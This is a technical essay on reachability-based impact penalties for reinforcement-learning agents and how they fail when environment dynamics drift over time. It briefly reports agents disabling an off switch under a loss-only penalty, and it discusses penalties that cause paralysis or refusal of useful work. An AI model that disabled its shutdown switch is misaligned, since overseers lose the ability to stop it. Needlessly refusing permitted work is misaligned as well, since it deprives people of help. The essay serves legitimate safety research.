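# Reachability-Based Impact Measures and Their Baselines When the Environment's Dynamics Drift

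## How an agent can be penalized for side effects

An impact measure is a formula that calculates how much an AI agent has changed its surroundings. A designer can subtract the result from the agent's reward to discourage side effects, which are disruptions of the environment that the task did not require. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Two of the best-known impact measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, compare what the agent could still do after acting with what it could have done otherwise.

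### The setting

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, r, p, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the agent stands and whether the vase is whole. $A$ is the set of actions. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the points the agent earns for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward $k$ steps ahead by multiplying it by $\gamma^k$. The transition function $p(s'|s,a)$, also called the dynamics, gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It covers everything about how the world responds, such as vases breaking when something hits them, broken vases staying broken, and a conveyor belt moving one square per step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action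 in each state.

Impact measures also need an action that amounts to doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which introduced relative reachability, assumes a special "no-op" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world. For example, a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

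### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward function depends only on the box, so the robot gets the same reward for delivering it whether or not the vase breaks. If the straight path is even slightly quicker, the robot will knock the vase over.

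The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls, and furniture, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) calls this kind of listing labor-intensive and brittle. The difficulty resembles the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action does *not* change.

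Real machines have caused many side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) recounts how a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Current language-model agents cause side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the requested goal, so success at the task is weak evidence that the agent damaged nothing else.

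Making an omelette is a harder case. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with the vase example because both tasks lead, by default, to an irreversible act. The agent can walk around the vase by taking a little longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. In the taxonomy of Saisubramanian and colleagues, both effects are irreversible, but only the broken vase is avoidable. A good rule has to stop the agent from breaking the vase and let it break the eggs, without the designer having mentioned either.

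### Why a penalty and not a ban

The usual answer is to put a price on impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. In simplified notation:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The baseline $s'_t$ is the state to which the agent's actual state $s_t$ is compared, and the deviation measure $d$ computes how far apart the two are. The penalty weight $\lambda$, which Krakovna and colleagues write as $\beta$, sets how much a unit of deviation counts against a unit of task reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives an early version, which subtracts $\mu$ times the impact from the AI's utility. It adds that the task part should have an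 upper bound, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could offset any amount of damage. Later work often omits this condition. Newer work also uses this form of penalty. For example, in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action's utility is its outcome minus a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action.

Suppose, for illustration, that crossing the room earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and walking around the vase takes two extra steps. Suppose also that any irreparable breakage counts as a deviation of 1 and is penalized once. Breaking the vase then saves 2 points but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, while making an omelette earns 50 points and incurs the same penalty. Any weight $\lambda$ between 2 and 50 gives the behavior the designer wants in both cases. The agent breaks the vase if $\lambda = 1$, and if $\lambda = 60$ it leaves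 the eggs alone and does nothing at all, a condition called paralysis.

A simpler approach is to ban actions that would leave the agent unable to return to its starting state. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) considers machines like a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own from a crash. It restricts the agent to policies from which it could still return to its home state, with at least a chosen probability, whenever the experimenter calls a halt. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to bring the agent back to the start, and blocks any proposed action for which that policy's estimated value is too low. A ban seems right for a helicopter in training, but it fails for the cook because it forbids making an omelette, no matter how much someone wants one. Amodei and colleagues intended their impact penalty to give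 the agent a preference for less disruptive routes, or perhaps a limited budget of impact.

There is still a serious case for bans. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty turns a firm requirement into something the system can trade away. The weight sets an exchange rate but doesn't determine how much violation will occur, and lowering it relaxes the requirement even if the change looks like routine tuning. Their argument covers non-negotiable requirements that somebody has written down, and they accept penalties for softer preferences. Side effects mostly belong with the softer preferences, because nobody can list them all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the paper that introduced attainable utility preservation, do not assume that a designer could specify all the relevant constraints. The penalty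 therefore looks like the better tool here, but the objection still has some force. Under a penalty, the amount of protection depends on $\lambda$, $d$ and the task reward, so a shift in $d$ changes the protection even when $\lambda$ stays the same.

### Reachability

The deviation measure still needs a definition. One that counted changed objects or moved atoms would depend heavily on how the designer chose to describe the state. Reachability-based measures look instead at whether, and how quickly, the agent could get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

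$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a reachability discount, at most 1 and separate from the discount on reward. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state that the agent can reach for certain in three steps has reachability $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$. A state that it can never reach has reachability 0. The maximum runs over all policies, so what matters is the best route back, whether or not the agent would ever take it.

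To compute $R$, the agent works one step at a time:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_{z} p(z|x,a)\, R(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y, \qquad R(y;y) = 1$$

To calculate the reachability of $y$, we average its reachability over the possible next states for each action, take the highest average, and discount it by one step.

This notion is a little narrower than the everyday one. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a mark on a wall as reversible if anyone can paint over it, but $R$ is above zero only if some policy of the agent leads to the clean wall. That policy can be to wait for someone else to repaint the wall.

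Setting $\gamma_r = 1$ gives the undiscounted case, where time no longer matters. Krakovna and colleagues prove that reachability then becomes

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi P\left(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\right)$$

the highest probability with which the agent could ever get to $y$. The core of the proof is short. For any one policy, split the expectation into the runs that reach $y$ and the runs that never do. The runs that never arrive contribute $\gamma_r^\infty = 0$. In the others $\gamma_r^{N}$ climbs to 1 as $\gamma_r$ does, which leaves just the probability of arriving. The rest of the argument checks that the limit survives the maximum over policies, since the best policy may differ from one discount to the next.

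The two versions can disagree a lot. Suppose the agent has knocked over a lamp, and each attempt to set it upright works with probability $q$ and otherwise changes nothing. The recursion becomes $R = \gamma_r\,(q + (1-q)R)$, which solves to $R = \gamma_r q / (1 - \gamma_r(1-q))$. For $\gamma_r = 0.99$ this gives:

| Chance $q$ that one attempt works | Discounted reachability | Undiscounted reachability |
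|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discounted reachability falls as repair gets harder, while undiscounted reachability is 1 whenever repair is possible and 0 when it isn't. Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other, and informally describe it as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. In such an environment, undiscounted reachability is 1 everywhere, so no act counts as a loss.

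### One vase or a hundred

The obvious way to turn reachability into a penalty is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. This is the unreachability measure:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

An undiscounted reachability penalty applies only to acts that the agent may be unable to undo. The discounted version also gives reversible acts a small penalty, about 0.03 for an act that takes three steps to undo.

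This penalty cannot increase after the first irreversible act. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases, and the baseline is the state in which all of them are whole. If the agent breaks one and cannot mend it, the baseline state becomes unreachable, so $R = 0$ and the penalty is 1, its maximum. The penalty stays at 1 if the agent then breaks the other ninety-nine, so it only deters the agent from breaking the first. This is particularly bad when the task itself requires an irreversible act, as making the omelette does. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that rewarding an agent for reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike.

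In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid environment by Leike and colleagues. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so the exact starting state is unreachable on both paths. Both paths therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one because each extra step lowers its reward. On a scale where 1 is the safe path, the agent with the unreachability penalty averaged 0 over 20 runs with every baseline they tried, even with the best of eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300. An agent with no penalty also scored 0.

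The measure can also reach its maximum when the agent does not cause the change. In another of their environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi away, and the starting state can no longer be reached whatever the agent does. The penalty stays at 1 throughout, so it does not influence the agent's behavior.

Relative reachability avoids this problem by averaging the loss of reachability over all states instead of using just one. Attainable utility preservation does something similar with a set of reward functions in place of states. Both led the agent to take the safe path in the box environment.

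### The baseline, and the assumption underneath

The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of deviation measure, and three baselines are in common use. The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that in this literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance. Each baseline creates its own odd incentives.

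All of these components depend on the transition function $p$. The recursion for $R(x;y)$ is a sum over $p$, and both inaction baselines come from running $p$ forward with no-ops in place of the agent's actions. Even a sensible choice of $\lambda$ stays sensible only while breakages remain about as permanent as they were when the designer chose it. The definition of a Markov decision process gives $p$ no time index, so $p$ is the same function at every step.

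In real environments, the dynamics may change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt to changing conditions, lists dynamics that vary over time, written $P_t$, among the standard ways an environment can change. Suppose the lamp's repair chance falls from 0.1 to 0 because the only replacement parts have gone. An agent that still uses the old $p$ computes a deviation of 0.09 for a loss that is now permanent, and the penalty may be too weak to prevent that loss. If the agent instead uses the new $p$, and many ordinary acts have become irreversible under it, a penalty weight that worked well last month may make the no-op the agent's best action. The question is when a change in the dynamics makes the penalty too weak and when it makes the no-op the best action, and how far that depends on the choice of deviation measure and baseline.

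## What it means for dynamics to drift

Dynamics drift when an environment's rules change, not when only its state does. The agent may know the timetable for these changes or get no notice of them. The difference matters because a repair that works for scheduled changes does not work for unannounced ones.

### Moving states and moving rules

The state of an environment can change without the agent causing it while the transition function $p$ stays the same. In one of the conveyor-belt environments of Krakovna and colleagues, the belt moves after every action, and a vase that reaches the end breaks. The same transition function describes these changes at every step. Krakovna and colleagues call such environments "dynamic", which is easy to confuse with drift. Their sushi belt tests whether a penalty leads the agent to stop changes it did not cause, also under a fixed $p$. No published experiment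 with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation seems to use a $p$ that itself changes.

As an example of a scheduled change, suppose the lamp from the earlier example can only be mended at a workshop that closes at six. The lamp gets mended if the agent takes it there at five but not at seven, even though the lamp and the agent are in the same state both times. An agent that knows the opening hours needs to plan around them but has nothing to learn about the dynamics. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of planning problem from its own, in which the agent doesn't know the dynamics. Its example is a Mars rover whose wheels slip at rates that vary with the soil and the light. The rover knows how fast the slip rates can change but has to estimate the rates themselves.

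An agent may be told more or less about a change in dynamics. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, uses a frozen lake that becomes more slippery. The agent may be told nothing, that the slipperiness has changed, or also by how much. Even the best-informed agent gets only an up-to-date model of the lake, not a forecast of how it will change. So an agent can know the present rules perfectly and still be wrong about whether it will be able to undo something next week.

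### Snapshots, forecasts and the speed of drift

To write drift down, we give the transition function a time index, so that $p_t(s'|s,a)$ is the rule in force at step $t$. One way to limit the speed of drift is to require that, for every state and action,

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|p_{t+1}(s'|s,a) - p_t(s'|s,a)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. For a repair that either works or fails, this distance is the change in the chance $q$ that it works. Over $k$ steps the distance can grow to at most $k\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a repair chance of 0.1 takes at least ten steps to fall to zero.

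This bound rules out sudden changes, such as a manufacturer discontinuing a part overnight. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the total change over the agent's lifetime, which allows one big jump followed by little change. Neither limit directly bounds changes in reachability. If $q$ falls from 0.01 to 0, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the undiscounted reachability of the upright lamp falls from 1 to 0.

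Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the fixed environment we get by freezing the rules at one moment a "snapshot". The snapshot dynamics at step $t$ are $p_t$, treated as if they would hold forever. In Musavi and Ornik (2026), *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, the agent plans with a snapshot by estimating the current dynamics and holding that estimate fixed as far ahead as it looks. Forecast dynamics are the whole sequence $p_t, p_{t+1}, p_{t+2}, \ldots$ that the agent expects.

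Each gives its own version of reachability. The snapshot version puts $p_t$ into the recursion from the previous section at every step. The forecast version moves the index forward as the agent moves:

$$R_t(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p_t(z|x,a)\, R_{t+1}(z;y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y, \qquad R_t(y;y) = 1$$

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) indexes ordinary reward values by time in the same way. Extending this to reachability is simple, but the numbers that follow are illustrations, not published results.

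Suppose each attempt to repair the lamp works with probability 0.1, and parts will be available for exactly three more attempts. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the upright lamp's snapshot reachability is 0.91 and its forecast reachability is 0.27. The unreachability penalty for knocking the lamp over is therefore 0.09 under the snapshot and 0.73 under the forecast, about eight times as large, even though both use the same current dynamics. The snapshot can also overstate the penalty. If repair is impossible today but parts arrive in five steps, the penalty is 1, the maximum, under the snapshot and 0.14 under the forecast.

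An agent without a forecast can still use a bound on the drift. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner assumes that the dynamics will change in the worst way the bound allows. For the lamp with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the worst case is a repair chance of 0.10, then 0.08, and so on down to zero, which gives a reachability of 0.26. This assumption is cautious, and in an environment where most things could get worse, it would penalize nearly everything heavily.

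### Adding the clock to the state

The standard trick for making the rules fixed again is to add the time to the state. Chen and Allen trace one version to work from 2018 that replaced the state $s_t$ with the pair $(t, s_t)$. The new transition function leads from $(t,s)$ to $(t+1,s')$ with probability $p_t(s'|s,a)$. This function doesn't change over time, because "the workshop closes at six" is now a fact about which states lead where. The trick helps agents optimize task rewards. In a small grid environment with changing dynamics, Chen and Allen found that standard Q-learning, the algorithm that Krakovna and colleagues used for their agents, failed to find the best policy, while versions with time-indexed values found it.

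Including the time in the state causes a problem for reachability, because the agent can never return to an earlier time. Suppose the agent is in $(t,x)$ and the baseline is $(t,x')$, with $x$ different from $x'$. Any action takes the agent to time $t+1$, so it can't reach $(t,x')$, even if it could easily turn $x$ into $x'$. The unreachability measure is then 1, its maximum, for every deviation from an inaction baseline. With the starting-state baseline, it is 1 from the first step onward, even if the agent does nothing.

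No penalty weight fixes this. Suppose crossing the room past the vase earns 50 points minus 1 per step, and the straight path takes ten steps. The state includes the agent's position, so each step it spends away from where it would otherwise be counts as a maximal deviation and incurs the full penalty, $\lambda$. The trip is therefore worth $40 - 10\lambda$. The agent stays where it is if $\lambda$ is above 4, and goes straight through the vase if $\lambda$ is below 4, because walking around takes two more steps at the full penalty and breaking the vase adds nothing to a penalty already at its maximum.

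Relative reachability works much better under drift because it counts only states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now. Past states can't be reached from either the baseline or the current state, so they don't count. Future states count only if the agent's deviation from the baseline has made them unreachable.

A lamp with two states, upright and fallen, illustrates this. The episode has ten moments, numbered 0 to 9, which gives 20 time-stamped states. At moment 4 the lamp is fallen because of the agent, but in the baseline it is upright. The agent can always knock over an upright lamp, and we ignore discounting.

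| When repair works | Unreachability, with clock | Relative reachability, with clock | Relative reachability, snapshot without clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, in one step | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only from moment 7 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Never | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If repair works now, the agent has lost one state, "upright at moment 4", out of 20. If repair only works from moment 7, the lamp can be upright again at moment 8, so the agent has lost the four upright states from moment 4 to moment 7. If repair never works, the agent has lost all six upright states from moment 4 to the end. When the state includes the clock, relative reachability in effect measures how long the loss lasts. The snapshot in the last column gives the same penalty for a temporary loss and a permanent one.

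Including the clock in the state also causes problems. The formula divides by all 20 states, including past ones, so a permanent breakage counts for 0.50 at moment 0 and only 0.10 at moment 8. To deter a shortcut worth 2 points, $\lambda$ has to be above 4 at the start and above 20 near the end. Dividing by only the present and future states would fix this, because the breakage would then count for 0.50 at any moment. The number of states is a harder problem. Krakovna and colleagues already describe the exact measure as intractable beyond small grid environments, because it needs the reachability between all pairs of states. Adding 20 moments to an environment with 100 states raises the number of pairs from ten thousand to four million. If there is no final moment, there are infinitely many time-stamped states, and a plain average over them no longer makes sense.

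The trick also assumes that the agent can find out what $p_t$ will be. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call adding time to the state trivial when the agent can replay the same episode many times, since it then learns what happens at each moment. An agent that goes through its environment only once can't explore later times in advance. For such an agent, adding time handles scheduled changes but helps little with unannounced ones.

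### What the state description leaves out

Adding the clock to the state is a poor choice if something else causes the change. Repair became impossible at step 400 because the parts ran out. If the state records the stock of parts, the rule "repair works with probability 0.1 if there is a part, and 0 otherwise" never changes. Unlike the clock, the stock can also go back up, so the agent can return to an earlier state and the unreachability measure works as intended again.

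Whether an environment's dynamics drift depends on what the description of its state leaves out. In the conveyor belt example, suppose the description records whether the vase is whole but not where it is on the belt. The vase survives several no-ops, then breaks on the next one. To an agent with this description, the dynamics seem to have changed. If the description also includes the vase's position, there is no drift.

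In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a review of agents that keep learning through change, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) describe two views of drift, which they treat as complementary. In the first, parts of the environment actually depend on time. In the second, the physics of the world is constant, and the apparent change comes from things the agent doesn't observe. They consider the second view realistic for humans, who live among a huge number of other agents that change their behavior for reasons nobody else can see.

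More recent work builds the hidden cause into the model. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a transition function that depends on an unobserved quantity, which can follow a noisy sine wave, so old conditions return. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that imperfect perception can also produce apparent drift. For example, if a robot's camera has slipped, its repairs may seem to have stopped working even though only its view of them has changed.

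A designer therefore has some choice about whether to include the cause of drift in the state. Doing so is the best option where possible, since the original definitions then apply unchanged. It is often impossible, because nobody can list everything that might affect whether a lamp is repairable. Any causes left out of the state appear as drift in $p_t$.

### Drift that the agent cannot see

Some drift leaves no trace in anything the agent observes. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study machines with a fault in a part they aren't currently using, such as a robot joint that has weakened while the robot does a job that barely moves it. They call a change dormant under a policy $\pi$ if

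$$P^{\pi}_{\text{old}}(\text{trajectory}) = P^{\pi}_{\text{new}}(\text{trajectory})$$

for every course of events up to the moment when a new task arrives. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, its observations have exactly the same probabilities under the old rules and the new ones. Collecting more of them does not help, because they contain no information about the change.

Nguyen and Huynh do not discuss impact measures, but the paths that reachability depends on seem especially prone to this. A well-behaved agent seldom has anything to undo, so it may never take the best route back. If the lamp becomes impossible to repair while it is still upright, an agent that walks past it every day sees no change and still assigns a penalty of 0.09 to a fall. The way Krakovna and colleagues' agents learn reachability would make this worse. Each time the agent observes a transition, it makes a shortest-path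 update that can add or shorten a route but cannot remove one that has closed.

Even after the lamp has fallen, the agent is slow to learn whether the chance of repairing it has changed. If a repair attempt still worked one time in ten, it would take 29 failures in a row before the probability of such a run fell below 5%. A bound on the drift lets the agent calculate how uncertain it should be in the meantime. If the chance can drift by at most $\varepsilon = 0.005$ per step and the agent last knew it to be 0.1 twenty steps ago, the chance could now be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the snapshot penalty anything from 1 down to 0.05.

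The obvious remedy is to test for changes. Nguyen and Huynh's agent makes small, targeted movements to find out which part has weakened. In a comparison across several simulated machines with equal budgets, it detected 76% of the changes, against 34% for random movements. Results varied a lot by machine. On a simulated humanoid, it detected only 16.5%, while the best rival method detected 24%. The setting also makes detection easier, since at most one part changes and the agent has a ready-made set of tests for each part.

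Twitching a joint is usually harmless, but the direct way to test whether a fallen lamp can still be repaired is to knock one over. Sometimes there is a less destructive check, such as phoning the supplier about parts. Where there isn't, the usual advice for changing environments conflicts with the impact penalty. Jali and colleagues argue that an agent has to explore more aggressively when the rules change, because an action that was bad before may since have become good. Musavi and Ornik's planner can add a bonus to the reward for actions whose effects are uncertain. If an agent has not repaired a lamp in months, that bonus would reward it for attempting a repair, which requires a fallen lamp.

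An impact penalty discourages this kind of experiment, so the opposite mistake can last even longer. If new parts make it possible to repair broken lamps that were previously beyond repair, an agent that avoids breaking lamps gets no evidence of the change and keeps taking detours that no longer protect anything.

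## Relative reachability when reversible acts become irreversible

After a repair shop shuts down, breaking a vase rules out more future states than it did before, so a good impact penalty should increase. Relative reachability can produce this increase if the agent discounts reachability and knows the current dynamics. The published method for learning reachability prevents the increase, and some changes in the dynamics make the measure fail even when the agent knows exactly what those changes will be.

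### Why only losses count

Krakovna and colleagues define the relative reachability measure as

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

For each state $s$, we take its reachability from the baseline state $s'_t$ and subtract its reachability from the agent's actual state $s_t$. If the result is negative, we replace it with zero. The penalty is the average of these values over all states. It can't exceed the average reachability from the baseline, because the agent can't lose more reachability than the baseline state provides.

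The average gives every state the same weight, so the state with the vase in pieces counts as much as the state with the vase whole. The formula doesn't distinguish desirable states from others, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability as protecting the agent's ability to reach desirable states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, as an extension.

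Because negative differences are replaced with zero, the agent gets no penalty for making a state easier to reach, such as when it frees a jammed door to a room. Using the absolute difference instead would penalize gains and losses alike, which Krakovna and colleagues warn can hinder desirable changes. The measure replaces negative differences for each state before averaging, so a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss in another. They contrast this with empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that put a vase on the conveyor belt in place of the sushi might have as much empowerment as before, so penalizing lost empowerment could fail to penalize the destruction of the vase.

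Ignoring gains in reachability can lead an agent to disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues also ran their agents in an environment where an off switch can end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for the absolute difference left it alone. This is probably because an agent that keeps running can reach more states, and the loss-only penalty doesn't count that gain.

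### A vase and a repair shop

Take an environment with just two states, in which a vase is either intact or broken. The agent can break an intact vase in one step, and each attempt to repair a broken one works with probability $q$. This is an illustration, not a published experiment. The recursion is the same as for the lamp:

$$R(\text{broken}; \text{intact}) = \frac{\gamma_r q}{1 - \gamma_r(1-q)}$$

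Suppose the agent breaks the vase, and in the baseline it is intact. The intact state had reachability 1 from the baseline and now has $R(\text{broken}; \text{intact})$, so the agent has lost the difference. The broken state has become slightly easier to reach, since the agent is already in it, and the formula sets that gain to zero. The penalty is therefore half of $1 - R(\text{broken}; \text{intact})$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$:

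| Chance $q$ that one repair attempt works | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.046 |
| 0.01 | 0.251 |
| 0.001 | 0.455 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

If the agent always knows the current $q$, the penalty follows the drift quite well. Suppose the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 10, the agent incurs the penalty once, and breaking the vase saves it 2 points. At $q = 0.1$ the agent would lose 0.46 points to the penalty, so it breaks the vase. At $q = 0.01$ it would lose 2.5 points, so it walks around the vase.

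The problem is worse with more vases, because each breakage adds half as much penalty as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, no repairs, and no discounting, in which breaking one vase in an intact room gives a penalty of 1/2. The same calculation extends to a hundred vases. Each vase is either intact or broken, so the first permanent breakage makes half of all the states unreachable. The second makes half of the remaining states unreachable, which adds 1/4 to the penalty, and the tenth adds about 0.001. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases about twice as much as breaking one, but hardly more than breaking ten.

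This weakens the protection when the shop closes. Suppose five vases are already broken at that moment. Nobody can mend them any more, so the states in which they are whole are unreachable whatever the agent does next. Under any of the three baselines, breaking a sixth vase now adds 1/64, or about 0.016, instead of the 0.5 that breaking the first would have added in an intact room. The penalty is smaller because fewer reachable states remain to be lost, while the formula still divides by the original number of states.

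### The jump without discounting

Undiscounted reachability, as in the lamp example, is 1 when repair is possible and 0 when it isn't. The penalty for breaking the vase therefore stays at zero for any $q$ above zero, however hard drift makes the repair, and jumps to 0.5 when $q$ reaches zero.

The jump is a known problem for long-run probabilities. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives almost the same two-state example. In one version the system never leaves the first state, and in the other it moves to the second with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The chance of ending up in the second state is 0 in one version and 1 in the other, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Chatterjee also proves that the jump cannot occur if both versions allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities. Chatterjee argues that this condition is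 often realistic, since people usually know which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities. But a shop that closes for good changes which transitions are possible, so the theorem doesn't rule out a jump when acts become irreversible.

Even when the possible transitions stay the same, small drifts in their probabilities can add up. Suppose a restoration has 200 stages, with the vase whole at one end and beyond saving at the other. The agent starts halfway, and each day's work either advances the restoration by one stage or sets it back by one, with equal probability, so the chance of success is 0.5. In another of Chatterjee's examples, which has this structure, a shift of 0.001 in the daily probability changes the chance of success by about 0.1.

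The jump at $q = 0$ also depends on the agent being able to retry forever without risk. Suppose each repair attempt also has a 5% chance of destroying the vase beyond repair. Undiscounted reachability is then $q/(q + 0.05)$, which is 0.67 at $q = 0.1$, 0.17 at $q = 0.01$ and 0.02 at $q = 0.001$. So undiscounted reachability can respond gradually to drift, but only where failed repairs can do permanent harm.

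A similar problem arises in automated planning. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) points out that an action can count as strongly reversible even though the cost of undoing it has no upper limit. In its example, a shopping agent has placed an order and wants to return to the state where the item is in its cart. Once the item has shipped, returning it costs 10, finding it again costs 1, and adding it to the cart costs 1, for a minimum of 12. But the item can sell out before the agent adds it, and the agent must then search again, which can happen any number of times.

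Canonaco and colleagues propose measuring either the lowest or the worst-case cost of undoing an act. If each attempt to repair the vase costs 1, the lowest cost is 1 for every $q$ above 0, and the worst-case cost is unlimited for every $q$ below 1. Neither measure therefore changes as $q$ drifts between 0 and 1. They leave out expected costs because their planning models contain no probabilities. Their approach would reflect a rise in the shop's prices, but relative reachability would not, because its discount measures only time. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

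Drift is therefore a good reason to discount, but Krakovna and colleagues found that discounting can cause problems in fixed environments. With the inaction baseline, their discounted agent took a vase off a conveyor belt to collect its reward and then put it back to be smashed, while the undiscounted agent left it off the belt.

### Opening and closing hours

Now suppose the shop keeps hours and a repair always works on the first try while it is open. If the shop is closed and opens in $k$ steps, the agent can wait and then repair the vase, so the forecast reachability of the intact vase is $\gamma_r^{k+1}$. The snapshot treats the shop as permanently closed.

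| State of the shop | Snapshot penalty | Forecast penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, opens in 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.052 |
| Closed, opens in 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.319 |
| Open, closes after one more step | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the snapshot makes the penalty almost ten times too large, so an agent might refuse useful work at night that it would do in the morning. A forecast corrects this, and calculating it is a standard kind of problem. For example, Li and Guo (2025), in *Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles*, compute the best chance of reaching a target by a deadline while avoiding obstacles that change over time. They convert the problem into an equivalent two-dimensional model, solve that, and translate the answer back.

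The last row shows an error that a perfect forecast does not fix. The agent breaks the vase on its way across the room. The penalty is 0.005 because the agent could still turn around and have the vase repaired before the shop closes. But nothing rewards it for doing so, so it doesn't, and one step later the loss is permanent. Counting a route back that the agent won't take is fairly harmless under fixed dynamics, since the agent can still take it later, but under drift that route can disappear before the agent uses it.

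A forecast does help when repairs are slow, as with the lamp whose parts were running out. If each repair attempt works with probability 0.1, the penalty is 0.189 when the shop will close after ten attempts and 0.060 when it will close after thirty. The measure misses the most when an act is easy to undo now but will soon be impossible to undo.

One remedy would be to calculate reachability under the policy the agent will actually follow. But an agent heading for a goal seldom plans to come back, so nearly every step would then look irreversible. Another remedy is to check reachability again later. Inaction rollouts, which simulate futures where the agent does nothing, can partly do this if they use forecast dynamics.

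### How wrong the penalty can be when the dynamics are wrong

An agent rarely knows $p$ exactly, and drift makes its model more outdated with every step. To bound how much this can distort the penalty, suppose the agent's model $\hat{p}$ differs from the true dynamics $p$ by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance for every state and action, with both treated as fixed for now. Let $e$ be the largest error in reachability over all pairs of states.

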